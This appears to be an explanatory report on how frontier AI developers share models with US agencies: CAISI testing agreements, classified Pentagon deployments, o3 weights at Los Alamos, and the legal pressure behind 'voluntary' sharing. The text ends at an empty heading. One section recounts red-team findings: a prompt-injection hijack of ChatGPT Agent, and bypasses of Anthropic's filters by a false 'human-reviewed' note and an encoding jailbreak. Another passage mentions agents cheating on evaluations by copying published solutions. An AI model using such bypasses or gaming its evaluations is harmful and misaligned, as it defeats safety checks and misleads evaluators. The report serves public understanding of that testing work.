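# Voluntary sharing of frontier AI models with US agencies, and the legal pressure behind it

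## What does it mean to share an AI model with a US agency?

A handful of US companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and several share them with the federal government. Some agencies test models before public release, while others use them in their work, sometimes on classified networks, which are government networks separate from the public internet that may carry secret or top-secret information. Officials call the testing arrangements voluntary, but in 2026 the government also used its legal powers against Anthropic, one of the developers. Knowing what the companies can hand over helps in judging what they agreed to and how freely.

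### Weights and safeguards

An AI model of this kind is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The finished weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy and suitable chips and software can run the model without its developer. Training may take months, but the weights are easy to copy. A trillion weights at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

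Developers add safeguards to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Refusal training teaches the model to decline them. Filters are separate programs that check requests and answers and block some of them. Monitoring means the developer's staff and software watch accounts for signs of misuse. Refusal training changes the model's weights, so every copy of the weights includes it, though anyone who holds a copy can usually undo it with a little more training. Filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they are not included in a copy of the weights.

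### Three things a developer can hand over

Suppose a hypothetical model, Osprey, is unusually good at finding security holes in software, and its maker deals with one agency. An evaluator there has to find out how dangerous Osprey is, while a colleague in the same office is looking for something to steal.

The mildest arrangement is hosted access to the release version of the model. Osprey's weights stay on machines run by the company or its cloud provider, and the agency sends requests over a network, as any customer would. If the evaluator asks for a program that will break into a hospital's billing system, Osprey refuses or a filter cuts its reply short. This tests the safeguards but reveals little about whether Osprey could write the program. A thief using the evaluator's password would meet the same refusals. The most valuable thing to steal is probably the agency's own questions, if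 somebody saved them. Once the company notices the theft and cancels the password, the thief has gained roughly what a paying customer could have had, plus a few weeks' head start if Osprey is not yet on sale.

Sandia National Laboratories, one of the Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories, has a similar arrangement. According to its *SandiaAI chat*, the laboratory set up a separate instance of ChatGPT in Azure, Microsoft's commercial cloud, so that employees could ask sensitive but unclassified questions.

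Now suppose the company gives the agency hosted access to a reduced-safeguard model, a version of Osprey with some or all of the safeguards removed. The evaluator repeats the request about the billing system. This time Osprey tries to write the program, and the evaluator can test whether it works. Evaluators want this result because a refusal can hide an ability that a criminal could use after finding a way around the refusals. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. NIST did not state whether the evaluators reach those models over a network or hold copies.

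A password to the reduced-safeguard Osprey is much more useful to the thief. The thief can use it to get working attack programs, and the company can't recover any already saved to a private drive. But the model stays in the building where it runs, so the thief has to request the programs one at a time, over a connection the company can monitor and cut.

Giving the agency a copy of the weights removes that last protection. The agency installs Osprey on its own machine and runs it for as long as it likes. The company can't see the requests or switch the model off. If it later withdraws Osprey from sale over a fault, the agency's copy keeps working. The agency can also train Osprey further on secret data, or train the refusals out of it. A contract may forbid some of this, but the company can no longer enforce it by cutting off access. A thief who copies the files can do all the same things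 without being bound by a contract. The thief could rent or borrow enough chips to run Osprey, strip out the refusals, and sell the result to a foreign intelligence service. The company can't revoke the thief's access and may never find out about the theft. Encryption and guarded rooms make such a theft harder but don't limit the damage once it has succeeded.

How hard it would be to stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights is a matter of judgement. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that protecting weights from foreign adversaries would take unprecedented security, comparing it to the wartime secrecy of Los Alamos.

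Los Alamos is also where a developer is known to have delivered a copy of its model. In a passage quoted by the AI safety researcher van der Weij in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, the Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026) describes an OpenAI representative arriving at the laboratory in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases. The briefcases held the weights of o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest reasoning models. That August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer it had moved to a classified network earlier in the year. Researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia share the machine, and the planned work includes studies of how plutonium ages.

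Few public documents specify what developers share with agencies. They usually call it "access", which can mean anything from a password to a drive full of weights. The government's first testing agreements provided for "access to major new models" before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The executive order of June 2026, printed in full in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also requests "access" from developers. It sets conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity and "insider-risk" (the risk from people inside an organization), but doesn't specify the form of access.

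### Testing a model and using it

Agencies want models for two purposes, testing and use. In testing, evaluators try to find out what a model can do, especially what harm it could help someone cause. Testing before public release is called pre-deployment testing. In use, the model does the agency's own work, such as writing code, summarising intelligence or analysing experiments.

Testing and use call for different terms of sharing. A test needs few people and limited time, and it goes better with the safeguards off. Use can involve an enormous number of people and go on for years. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work with AI, had drawn more than 1.3 million users in five months, according to the department's count in DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). Use also raises the question, which testing mostly avoids, of whether the developer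 may rule out certain tasks. An any-lawful-use clause lets the government use the model for every purpose the law allows, so the developer cannot rule out any lawful task.

In practice, the same test can inform both defense and offense. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, explains that the June order has agencies assess how advanced models might serve both defensive and offensive cyber operations. If Osprey breaks into the test network, people who defend such networks can use the result to prepare for attacks, and government hackers can use it to judge whether the model would help in their own operations.

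Five parts of the government come up again and again:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office within NIST and so within the Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with their developers.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, decides under the June order which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models".
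- The Pentagon, or Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, is mainly a buyer and user.
- The Energy Department's laboratories, among them Los Alamos and Sandia, use models for nuclear weapons work and other science, and Los Alamos has helped OpenAI assess its models as well.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, decides which goods and technologies need a licence before they go abroad, and it can do so without any agreement from the company concerned.

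CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until 3 June 2025, when the commerce secretary announced the change, according to ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). In the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. This report uses "CAISI" because most of the events below happened under that name. The office is small for its task. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its mandate, as described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to make "voluntary agreements" with developers and to lead the unclassified evaluations. The classified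 benchmarks are handled through the process that the June order set up.

### What "voluntary" means

From here on, an arrangement counts as voluntary if no law obliges the developer to agree to it, whether or not the developer is legally bound afterwards. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the first testing agreements as not legally binding, so a developer could presumably walk away from one later. A company that signs a Pentagon contract has legal obligations from then on. Both arrangements count as voluntary because no law required the companies to sign.

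The June 2026 order passes this test easily. Its section on frontier models sets up what it calls a voluntary framework and states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. The order imposes no duty to cooperate, but its closing provisions preserve every authority that other laws give the agencies, so officials could still use those authorities against a company that refuses.

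The US government has considerable legal tools for putting pressure on AI companies. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct companies to give priority to national defence orders. A supply-chain risk designation shuts a supplier out of some or all federal systems and contracts. Export controls can stop a company from offering a model to foreigners without a licence. Only the Defense Production Act could create anything like a duty to supply a model. The designation and export controls can hurt a company financially, but they leave it legally free to refuse.

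If Osprey's maker declines to hand over a reduced-safeguard version, it breaks no law. There may be no consequences, or the agency might give its next contract to a competitor, or an official might mention an export review over the phone. The refusal is voluntary in each case. Agreeing would also have been voluntary, even if the company did so only to avoid the phone call. Determining whether a particular developer faced such consequences therefore takes evidence beyond the fact that sharing was voluntary.

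The law firm Ropes & Gray's alert *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the June order "voluntary in form" but pointed to the large apparatus it builds. The trade publication TechTarget doubted that participation would be optional in practice for companies that hold or are bidding for federal contracts. The Congressional Research Service raised the opposite concern, that some models may go untested if developers really can decline. It also warned that companies that take part might face more probing questions about a model's design and training data.

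The administration presents all this as partnership. At the launch of an industry accord in September, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). But much of the detail is not public. A White House official said the government had settled its new cybersecurity tests, but did not immediately explain what they would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). More than a month later, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House had still not released the framework.

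### Chronology, August 2024 to November 2026

- 29 August 2024: The US AI Safety Institute announces the first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI.
- Summer 2025: The Pentagon unveils contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.
- Early 2026: After a dispute over military use of its models, the Pentagon moves to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sues.
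- 1 May 2026: The Pentagon announces agreements with eight companies, Anthropic not among them, for AI on its classified networks.
- 5 May 2026: CAISI announces new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which calls for a voluntary framework for access to covered frontier models.
- By 9 July 2026: The government has required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model, the Congressional Research Service notes.
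- 3 August 2026: A White House official says that the voluntary cybersecurity tests are final.
- 29 September 2026: The White House unveils a "super intelligence" executive order and an accord with the industry.
- 8 November 2026: The Associated Press reports that officials at the renamed CAISI have been told to report informally to a White House office.

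## What do the testing agreements with CAISI provide?

Under its testing agreements, CAISI examines a company's models before public release and tells the company about problems, which the company may choose to fix. Five developers had signed agreements by May 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Most public information about the agreements comes from press releases, which describe the purpose of the tests in some detail but are vague about what each side has promised.

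### From 2024 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic signed first, in August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. Each signed a memorandum of understanding, a document setting out how two parties intend to work together. The memoranda provided for access to major new models and for joint research on how to evaluate models' capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks, according to the American National Standards Institute's notice *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024).

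Sixteen companies had by then agreed to the Biden administration's voluntary safety commitments. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* pointed out that the memoranda went further, because they let the government review the models themselves. The US institute also planned to work with the UK AI Safety Institute to give the two companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

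Testing continued after the change of administration, but the official reasons for it changed. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took "Safety" out of the institute's name and called the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in the title of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The White House then directed CAISI, in its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them "as appropriate". It also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks.

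CAISI renegotiated the two memoranda to fit these priorities. In May 2026, a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* said the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". NIST attributed the changes to Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan, but didn't say which clauses changed or when.

The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. The headline of the announcement referred to "Frontier AI National Security Testing", where the 2024 headline had referred to "AI Safety Research, Testing and Evaluation". The stated aim in 2024 was safe and trustworthy AI, while in 2026 NIST listed information-sharing, voluntary improvements to products, and a clear understanding within government of what AI can do and of "the state of international AI competition". The planned research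 also changed, from reducing risks to "targeted research" on measuring capabilities and improving AI security.

It is harder to tell how much the tests themselves changed. Whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon is both a safety question and a national security question, and an evaluator would probably test it the same way in either case. In Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, two people familiar with CAISI's role said the office was continuing its model testing and research as before. The interest in competition is a clearer change, because a government that wants to know how far American models are ahead of Chinese ones has a reason to test even a model that nobody thinks is dangerous.

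In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as head of CAISI four days after he started. Transformer reports that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Chris Fall was leading CAISI by the time of the May agreements.

### How an evaluation works

To begin an evaluation, the developer gives CAISI access to a model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. This can happen before or after release, and some of the models CAISI has tested had not been released by May 2026. The agreements are separate from the window of up to 30 days that the June 2026 order asks developers for.

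CAISI's staff then test what the model can do. Transformer describes the office's technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work at OpenAI on alignment, which means making models do what people intend. CAISI's current mandate tells it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". NIST gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, all of which involve a person misusing a model. The list is open-ended, so CAISI could presumably also test whether a model resists human control, though the mandate doesn't mention this. The mandate also covers looking for backdoors and other covert behaviour in the models of foreign adversaries.

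Cyber skills are comparatively easy to measure. Evaluators can put Osprey, the hypothetical model from earlier, on a practice network and count how often it breaks in. They can't let it make a nerve agent, so for chemistry they have to judge its written answers. If Osprey suggests a way around a step at which amateurs usually fail, someone has to judge whether it would work. The people who can may be weapons specialists who aren't allowed to discuss it outside a secure room.

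The agreements allow evaluators from other parts of the government to take part through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes from several agencies. NIST reports that the agreements "support testing in classified environments", but it did not disclose how many classified tests have taken place or on which models.

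A test can also overstate a model's abilities. CAISI's research blog has an entry about cheating on evaluations of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. If Osprey finds a published solution to a hacking exercise and copies it, a high score is evidence that it can search the web, but little evidence that it can break into a network nobody has written about. Evaluators therefore need to read the record of what the model did as well as the score.

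After testing, the developer hears about problems. The May announcement mentions "driving voluntary product improvements", so the company decides what to do about them. NIST says that evaluators from across government regularly give feedback through the taskforce, but doesn't make clear whether this goes straight to the developer or to CAISI first. If the tests show that Osprey can take over a hospital's computers, its maker can retrain it, add a filter, delay the launch or release it anyway. Transformer notes that no law requires companies or other parts of the government to act on CAISI's findings. Officials would have to use some other power to stop a release.

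By 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements. The total covers tests before and after release, and NIST doesn't break it down by company. An evaluation could range from a quick check of one ability to weeks of work by several agencies, so the total is weak evidence of how thoroughly CAISI examined any particular model.

### Flaws that CAISI has found

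The most detailed results on record come from the developers. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security holes in ChatGPT Agent, which uses a web browser and other software on a customer's behalf. OpenAI at first thought its other protections made the holes useless to an attacker. CAISI's testers then combined the holes with a hijacking attack, which feeds an agent instructions its user never gave, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonated the customer on websites where the customer was logged in. OpenAI said it fixed the holes within one business day.

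Anthropic published its own account that month. It had let CAISI and the British institute attack the filters that screen conversations with its Claude models for dangerous content. The testers got an exchange past a filter by adding a note falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed it. They also developed a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards for many forbidden requests, by encoding the conversation so that the filters didn't recognise it. Anthropic patched the first weakness. It reported that the second led it to restructure its safeguards, since a patch would have stopped only that version of the attack.

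Both cases suggest that the testing can be useful to the companies as well as to the government. But the companies chose what to disclose, and a company is much more likely to write about a flaw it has fixed than about one it hasn't. Anthropic's account also covers the work of two institutes, so it's hard to tell how much CAISI contributed.

There is less evidence for 2026. OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI, according to Transformer. CAISI may have found less, since the British institute has more than three times the staff and a much larger budget. CAISI may also have found flaws that the companies left out, or its findings may have been classified. The documents therefore don't show whether CAISI's tests led to any changes in the models.

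### What the parties have signed

The 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and their renegotiated versions are all memoranda of understanding. Jackson described the 2024 versions as not legally binding. Such memoranda usually aren't, but they can include binding clauses, for example on confidentiality, so some terms of these agreements could still be enforceable.

The form of the three newer agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, is less clear. NIST calls them only "agreements", but it is more precise about some of its other partnerships. It describes CAISI's arrangement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying, as a memorandum of understanding. It calls the one with OpenMined, a non-profit, a collaborative research and development agreement, a type that federal laboratories use for joint work with outside partners and that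 can bind both sides. The three companies may have signed either kind of document, or something else.

NIST announced all five agreements in summaries that don't reproduce the texts or include any terms for withdrawal. Under an informal memorandum, either CAISI or the developer could presumably withdraw freely, while a binding research agreement might require some notice. The summaries also omit what would then happen to a copy of a model that CAISI already held, or to test results that the company wanted to keep private. NIST says it drafted the agreements with the flexibility to respond quickly to progress in AI. This may mean that the parties can adjust the tests without signing a new document, but it's too vague to rely on.

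No statute sets out CAISI's duties, so a commerce secretary can rename the office or give its work to somebody else. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill the House science committee took up in the last week of June 2026, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that the bill would let CAISI do roughly what it already does, a little better and a little more. The bill would make the office harder to abolish, but it wouldn't necessarily make developers any more obliged to cooperate with it.

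### The pressure on Meta

By June 2026, Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement to share its models for review. On 23 June, the New York Times reported that the Trump administration was pressing Meta to sign one. The administration made the request in confidential emails, and the newspaper learned of it from four people, according to Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026). Meta said publicly that it was "working through the details" and hoped to sign soon. A Commerce Department spokesman told Quartz (2026) only that CAISI engages companies about voluntary agreements.

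Meta had long been known for its open-source Llama models, whose weights anyone could download. CAISI could test such a model on the day of its release without Meta's permission. Quartz contrasts Llama with Muse Spark, the model Meta launched in April 2026. If Meta keeps the weights of its newest models private, the government needs its cooperation to access them early or with the safeguards off, which may be part of why officials wanted an agreement.

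The Times report appeared less than two weeks after the government restricted access to Anthropic's newest models, which Meta's managers almost certainly knew. But Reuters reports no threat attached to the request, and Meta's statement reads as if the company was negotiating terms. Companies may also agree because they want to. Being the only company to refuse is awkward in itself, especially if its model later turns out to be dangerous and every competitor can say that the government looked at theirs.

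It isn't publicly known whether Meta has signed a testing agreement with CAISI. Reuters' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump White House* (2026) reported that staff from the four companies were due to meet the president's advisers on 4 August to discuss voluntary safety testing, but a company could attend with or without an agreement. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive helped to shape it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as dealing with internal controls, audits and board oversight, so Meta's part in it is no evidence that CAISI can test Meta's models before release.

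### What CAISI may publish

The May announcement contains no rule about publication. The early memoranda evidently allowed some, because in late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. By 2026 the administration was disclosing less, even about the agreements themselves.

On 11 May, six days after the Commerce Department announced the three new agreements, the link to its announcement led to an error message. It later redirected to CAISI's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The department gave no explanation. NIST had also sent the announcement as an email bulletin, so the deletion hid little from the public. The deletion did not mean that the agreements had lapsed, as Reuters still listed Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in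 late June among the companies that had agreed to early access.

In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, the Wall Street Journal reported. One of them was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The instruction came days after that month's executive order, according to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The order divided responsibility for testing among several security agencies and gave CAISI no central role. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order was assigning CAISI's existing work to a new group.

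Senator Ted Budd (2026) of North Carolina, a Republican like the president, soon protested the instruction. He wrote about the reports to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. In the accompanying press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he argued that publication would help the United States keep its competitive edge in AI.

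Some CAISI evaluations still came out after the officials' reported instruction. NIST's website lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released after that instruction, on 16 June. In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a California Democrat, complained to the Commerce Department that CAISI's "latest evaluations" of Chinese models reportedly no longer covered content manipulation. He said this left the government less able to judge whether Chinese models spread disinformation.

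Officials may have lifted the halt after a few weeks, or it may never have applied to Chinese models. An exemption would fit CAISI's specific instruction in the Action Plan to publish on Chinese models. It would also make sense for an administration that sees AI as a race, since a report on a Chinese model's weaknesses embarrasses a competitor rather than an American company the government wants to succeed.

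The testing agreements matter for the American models. CAISI can evaluate GLM-5.2 without an agreement because Z.ai published the weights, but it needs one to test an unreleased model from Google DeepMind. If CAISI can't publish what it finds, outsiders depend on Google's account of the results. There are decent reasons for some secrecy. A full report on how testers broke a model's safeguards would help criminals, and a developer may be more willing to share an unfinished model if CAISI won't publicize its flaws. CAISI could address much of this concern by waiting to publish until the developer has fixed a flaw, or by publishing the score without the method.

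It is also unclear who would now make that decision. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, but by November 2026 its officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

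## How do frontier models run on classified networks?

CAISI borrows models for testing, but the Pentagon wants models in daily use by people who plan operations and read intelligence. Their data can't leave the classified networks, so a copy of the model's weights has to be on a machine inside the network, whatever the contract calls the arrangement. The arrangements differ mainly in who owns the machine and who maintains it.

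### Impact levels

The Pentagon assigns each cloud computing environment an "impact level", which sets how sensitive its data may be. Level 2 is for information that the public may see. Levels 4 and 5 are for controlled unclassified information, such as personnel files, which the department doesn't want to release. Impact Level 6 (IL6) covers data up to one level below top secret (SiliconANGLE, 2024), which in practice means secret. Above that, officials speak of IL7, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

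A cloud provider needs accreditation from the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's computer infrastructure. For IL6, the provider must keep the computers separate from those of its ordinary customers, connect them to the department's secret network instead of the internet, and staff them with people who hold security clearances. Even with accreditation, a program can't be used until the official responsible for the particular system reviews that system and the software that will run on it, then signs an authority to operate, accepting the remaining risk.

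Accreditation applies to the computing environment, not the model, so an AI developer can save a lot of time by running its model in an environment that another company has already had accredited. In November 2024, Palantir, which makes data software for military and intelligence customers, and Amazon's cloud business were among a limited number of companies with environments accredited at IL6, according to their joint press release with Anthropic on Business Wire.

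Approval can be slow even for unclassified work. GenAI.mil, which runs at IL5, offered Google's Gemini first, in December 2025, and officials expected ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to follow soon. They arrived on 31 August 2026 (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), after ChatGPT had gone through months of security testing (Tucker 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

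These checks mostly concern data security, so they are weak evidence that a model gives good answers. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser, told DefenseScoop that the department still had to train users against automation bias, the habit of leaving too much to a machine. Approved models also don't come with all their usual tools. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an anonymous official complained that GenAI.mil couldn't connect to an email inbox or other software, and estimated that four hours of work on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. Classified networks are even harder to connect to other systems.

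### From the developer to a classified cloud

Companies publish little about how weights reach a classified network, but most of the steps follow from the network's isolation. Suppose the Pentagon buys Osprey, the hypothetical model from earlier, and its maker picks a cloud provider with an accredited region, meaning a group of data centres that the provider runs as a unit. The maker encrypts the weights and sends them to the provider's ordinary cloud. The classified region has no open connection to that cloud, so cleared staff have to move the files across, for example on a drive or through a guarded gateway that inspects files before letting them in. The staff then check the files for malicious code and load the weights onto the region's servers.

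An analyst who asks Osprey about a suspicious ship sends the question over the classified network to those servers, and the answer comes back the same way, so nothing passes through the developer's offices. The developer's staff might notice signs of misuse by a commercial customer within minutes, but they see nothing of the agency's use unless the agency lets them. The developer can get clearances for a few employees and have them work inside the secure building, or the agency can send it a summary with the secrets removed.

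Updates have to be brought onto the classified network the same way as the original files. If Osprey's maker fixes a flaw on Tuesday, its commercial customers may have the fix on Wednesday, but the classified copy keeps the flaw until somebody brings in the new files and the responsible official accepts the change. The filters around the model are updated the same way, so they may miss newer jailbreaks, and the developer can't correct them from outside.

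The developer also cannot switch Osprey off from its headquarters. It can stop sending updates or ask the cloud provider to shut down the servers, which puts the provider in an awkward position between a supplier and the US military. The developer could also build in a licence that expires, but a buyer who needs the model in wartime has good reason to refuse that.

This is still formally hosted access, because the cloud provider runs the servers. In the commercial cloud, hosted access was the mildest arrangement because the developer could monitor use and cut users off. Here the developer has lost much of that monitoring and most of its ability to cut a user off. It still has some protection against copying, because as long as the provider controls the servers, the agency's users can send requests to Osprey but cannot open its files.

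### Claude through Palantir and Amazon

Anthropic's Claude was the first commercial large language model authorised for classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. It reached those networks through Palantir, an integrator, which is a company that builds other firms' products into a system for the customer. In November 2024 Palantir began offering Claude inside its AI platform at IL6. It made Claude available through SageMaker, an Amazon service for running models, in an environment supported by Amazon's cloud.

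Anthropic supplied the model, Amazon supplied the computing, and Palantir supplied the software that military users saw and the connection to their data. Palantir also put Claude into the Maven Smart System, its platform for sorting and analysing military intelligence. Anthropic later built Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. In a statement on its 2025 Pentagon contract, Anthropic said these models ran on Amazon's infrastructure and already served agencies "across the national security community".

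The weights of the classified Claude models were therefore almost certainly stored on machines in Amazon's cloud. It isn't public who held the encryption keys, or whether Palantir's staff could have copied the weights. It is also unclear what the highest classification level was at which Claude was used. The 2024 accreditation only went up to secret. Anthropic's description of its customers suggests that Claude was also used in Amazon's separate region for top-secret data, but it doesn't name the region.

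People close to the matter disagreed about how much Anthropic could see. In February 2026, one source told Axios (*Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*) that they doubted Anthropic's claim to have enough visibility into Pentagon operations to be comfortable with every use of Claude. Another source said the company did have visibility and was confident that users followed its policies. Both could be right if Anthropic relied on reports from cleared people or its partners, since such reports can reassure a company without letting it check each request.

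The Pentagon claimed that after the American raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic executive raised concerns about Claude's part in it. Anthropic denied this. If the Pentagon's account is right, the company probably wasn't following the operation as it happened.

### OpenAI's direct deployment

OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon for classified work on 27 February 2026, as the dispute with Anthropic came to a head. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes the set-up and quotes parts of the contract. The deployment is "cloud-only", so the models run in data centres and not on edge devices, which are computers in the field such as those aboard a drone.

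OpenAI keeps control of the protections around the model, which it calls the safety stack. These include classifiers, filtering programs that OpenAI runs and updates. The company said it would not supply models without safety training. OpenAI engineers with clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are to be "in the loop".

This puts the developer's staff inside the classified environment, which should make misuse easier to spot. If a classifier flags a request, a cleared OpenAI employee may be able to read it and object. But the employee couldn't describe a secret operation to colleagues who lack clearances, who might include the executives deciding how to respond. OpenAI also said the arrangement would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines. Its ability to do so depends on which records its staff may read and how quickly new classifiers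 can be added to the network, and OpenAI gave no details of either.

OpenAI argued that its approach was safer than that of other developers, which it said had reduced or removed their safeguards for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI had an interest in making that comparison, since it had just taken a contract that a competitor had turned down. Earlier that month, Axios had reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI all lifted their ordinary safeguards for the military's unclassified systems. If both accounts are accurate, OpenAI kept tighter control over the classified version than over the unclassified one. That would make some sense if, as a source told Axios, people using the unclassified systems mostly wanted help with slides.

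It isn't public who holds the weights. OpenAI's statement doesn't name a cloud provider, and Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* noted at the time that OpenAI wasn't yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses. Microsoft would have been the natural choice because it had hosted OpenAI's models for years and had its own classified data centres. Either company would hold the weights under whatever controls OpenAI had negotiated.

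The distinction between this pattern and the use of an integrator has since become less clear. By September 2026, military users had access to ChatGPT in Palantir's Maven, which previously offered Claude. OpenAI may run the same safety stack there and have its own staff monitor it, or Palantir may have taken over part of that work. Even less is known about who runs the servers for Grok and Gemini. Vincent reports only that suppliers, deployment methods and security levels vary between Pentagon workspaces.

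### o3 on a government supercomputer

The best-documented case of a developer handing over weights is at Los Alamos, which belongs to the Energy Department. That department has its own security rules, so the Pentagon's impact levels don't apply there.

Under the January 2025 agreement, OpenAI would work with Microsoft to deploy o1 or a related reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025). The laboratory announced that month that Venado would then move to a classified network. When OpenAI's representative arrived with the briefcases in May, the company had a newer model, o3, and delivered that instead.

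Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, each combining an ordinary processor with one suited to AI. In August 2025 it was the 19th-fastest supercomputer in the world. The laboratory's director, Thom Mason, said Venado was the first government computer of its kind to run OpenAI's reasoning models for national security work.

In this case, the weights are publicly known to be on a machine at Los Alamos, a laboratory that the contractor Triad National Security manages for the Energy Department. OpenAI kept some influence through the agreement, which provides for "careful and selective review of use cases" and for safety advice from OpenAI researchers with clearances. A review can stop a project if the laboratory follows its outcome. But OpenAI has no servers in the arrangement, so it presumably can't block a request that the laboratory decides to run.

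It is slightly unclear when the system moved to the classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory said in late August 2025 that the move had happened "earlier this year". Keating's article, as quoted by van der Weij, dates it to August and describes an initial period in which scientists used the system for a wide range of research. If that is right, the o3 weights spent about three months on a machine that wasn't yet on the secure network. The armed delivery would then have protected the weights only in transit, and their safety afterwards would have depended on the laboratory's ordinary precautions.

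The move cut off some scientific projects that had been using Venado. It also made the model available for weapons research, such as the search for a high explosive less likely to go off by accident. Demand was strong, and a staff member told Keating it was surprising how fast people became dependent on the tool.

When the article appeared in April 2026, o3 was about a year old and OpenAI had released several stronger models. To replace o3, the company presumably has to make another delivery, though it could use something other than briefcases. Los Alamos planned to start up two new AI supercomputers that summer, Mission and Vision, one for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science.

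### Which models are in use, and since when

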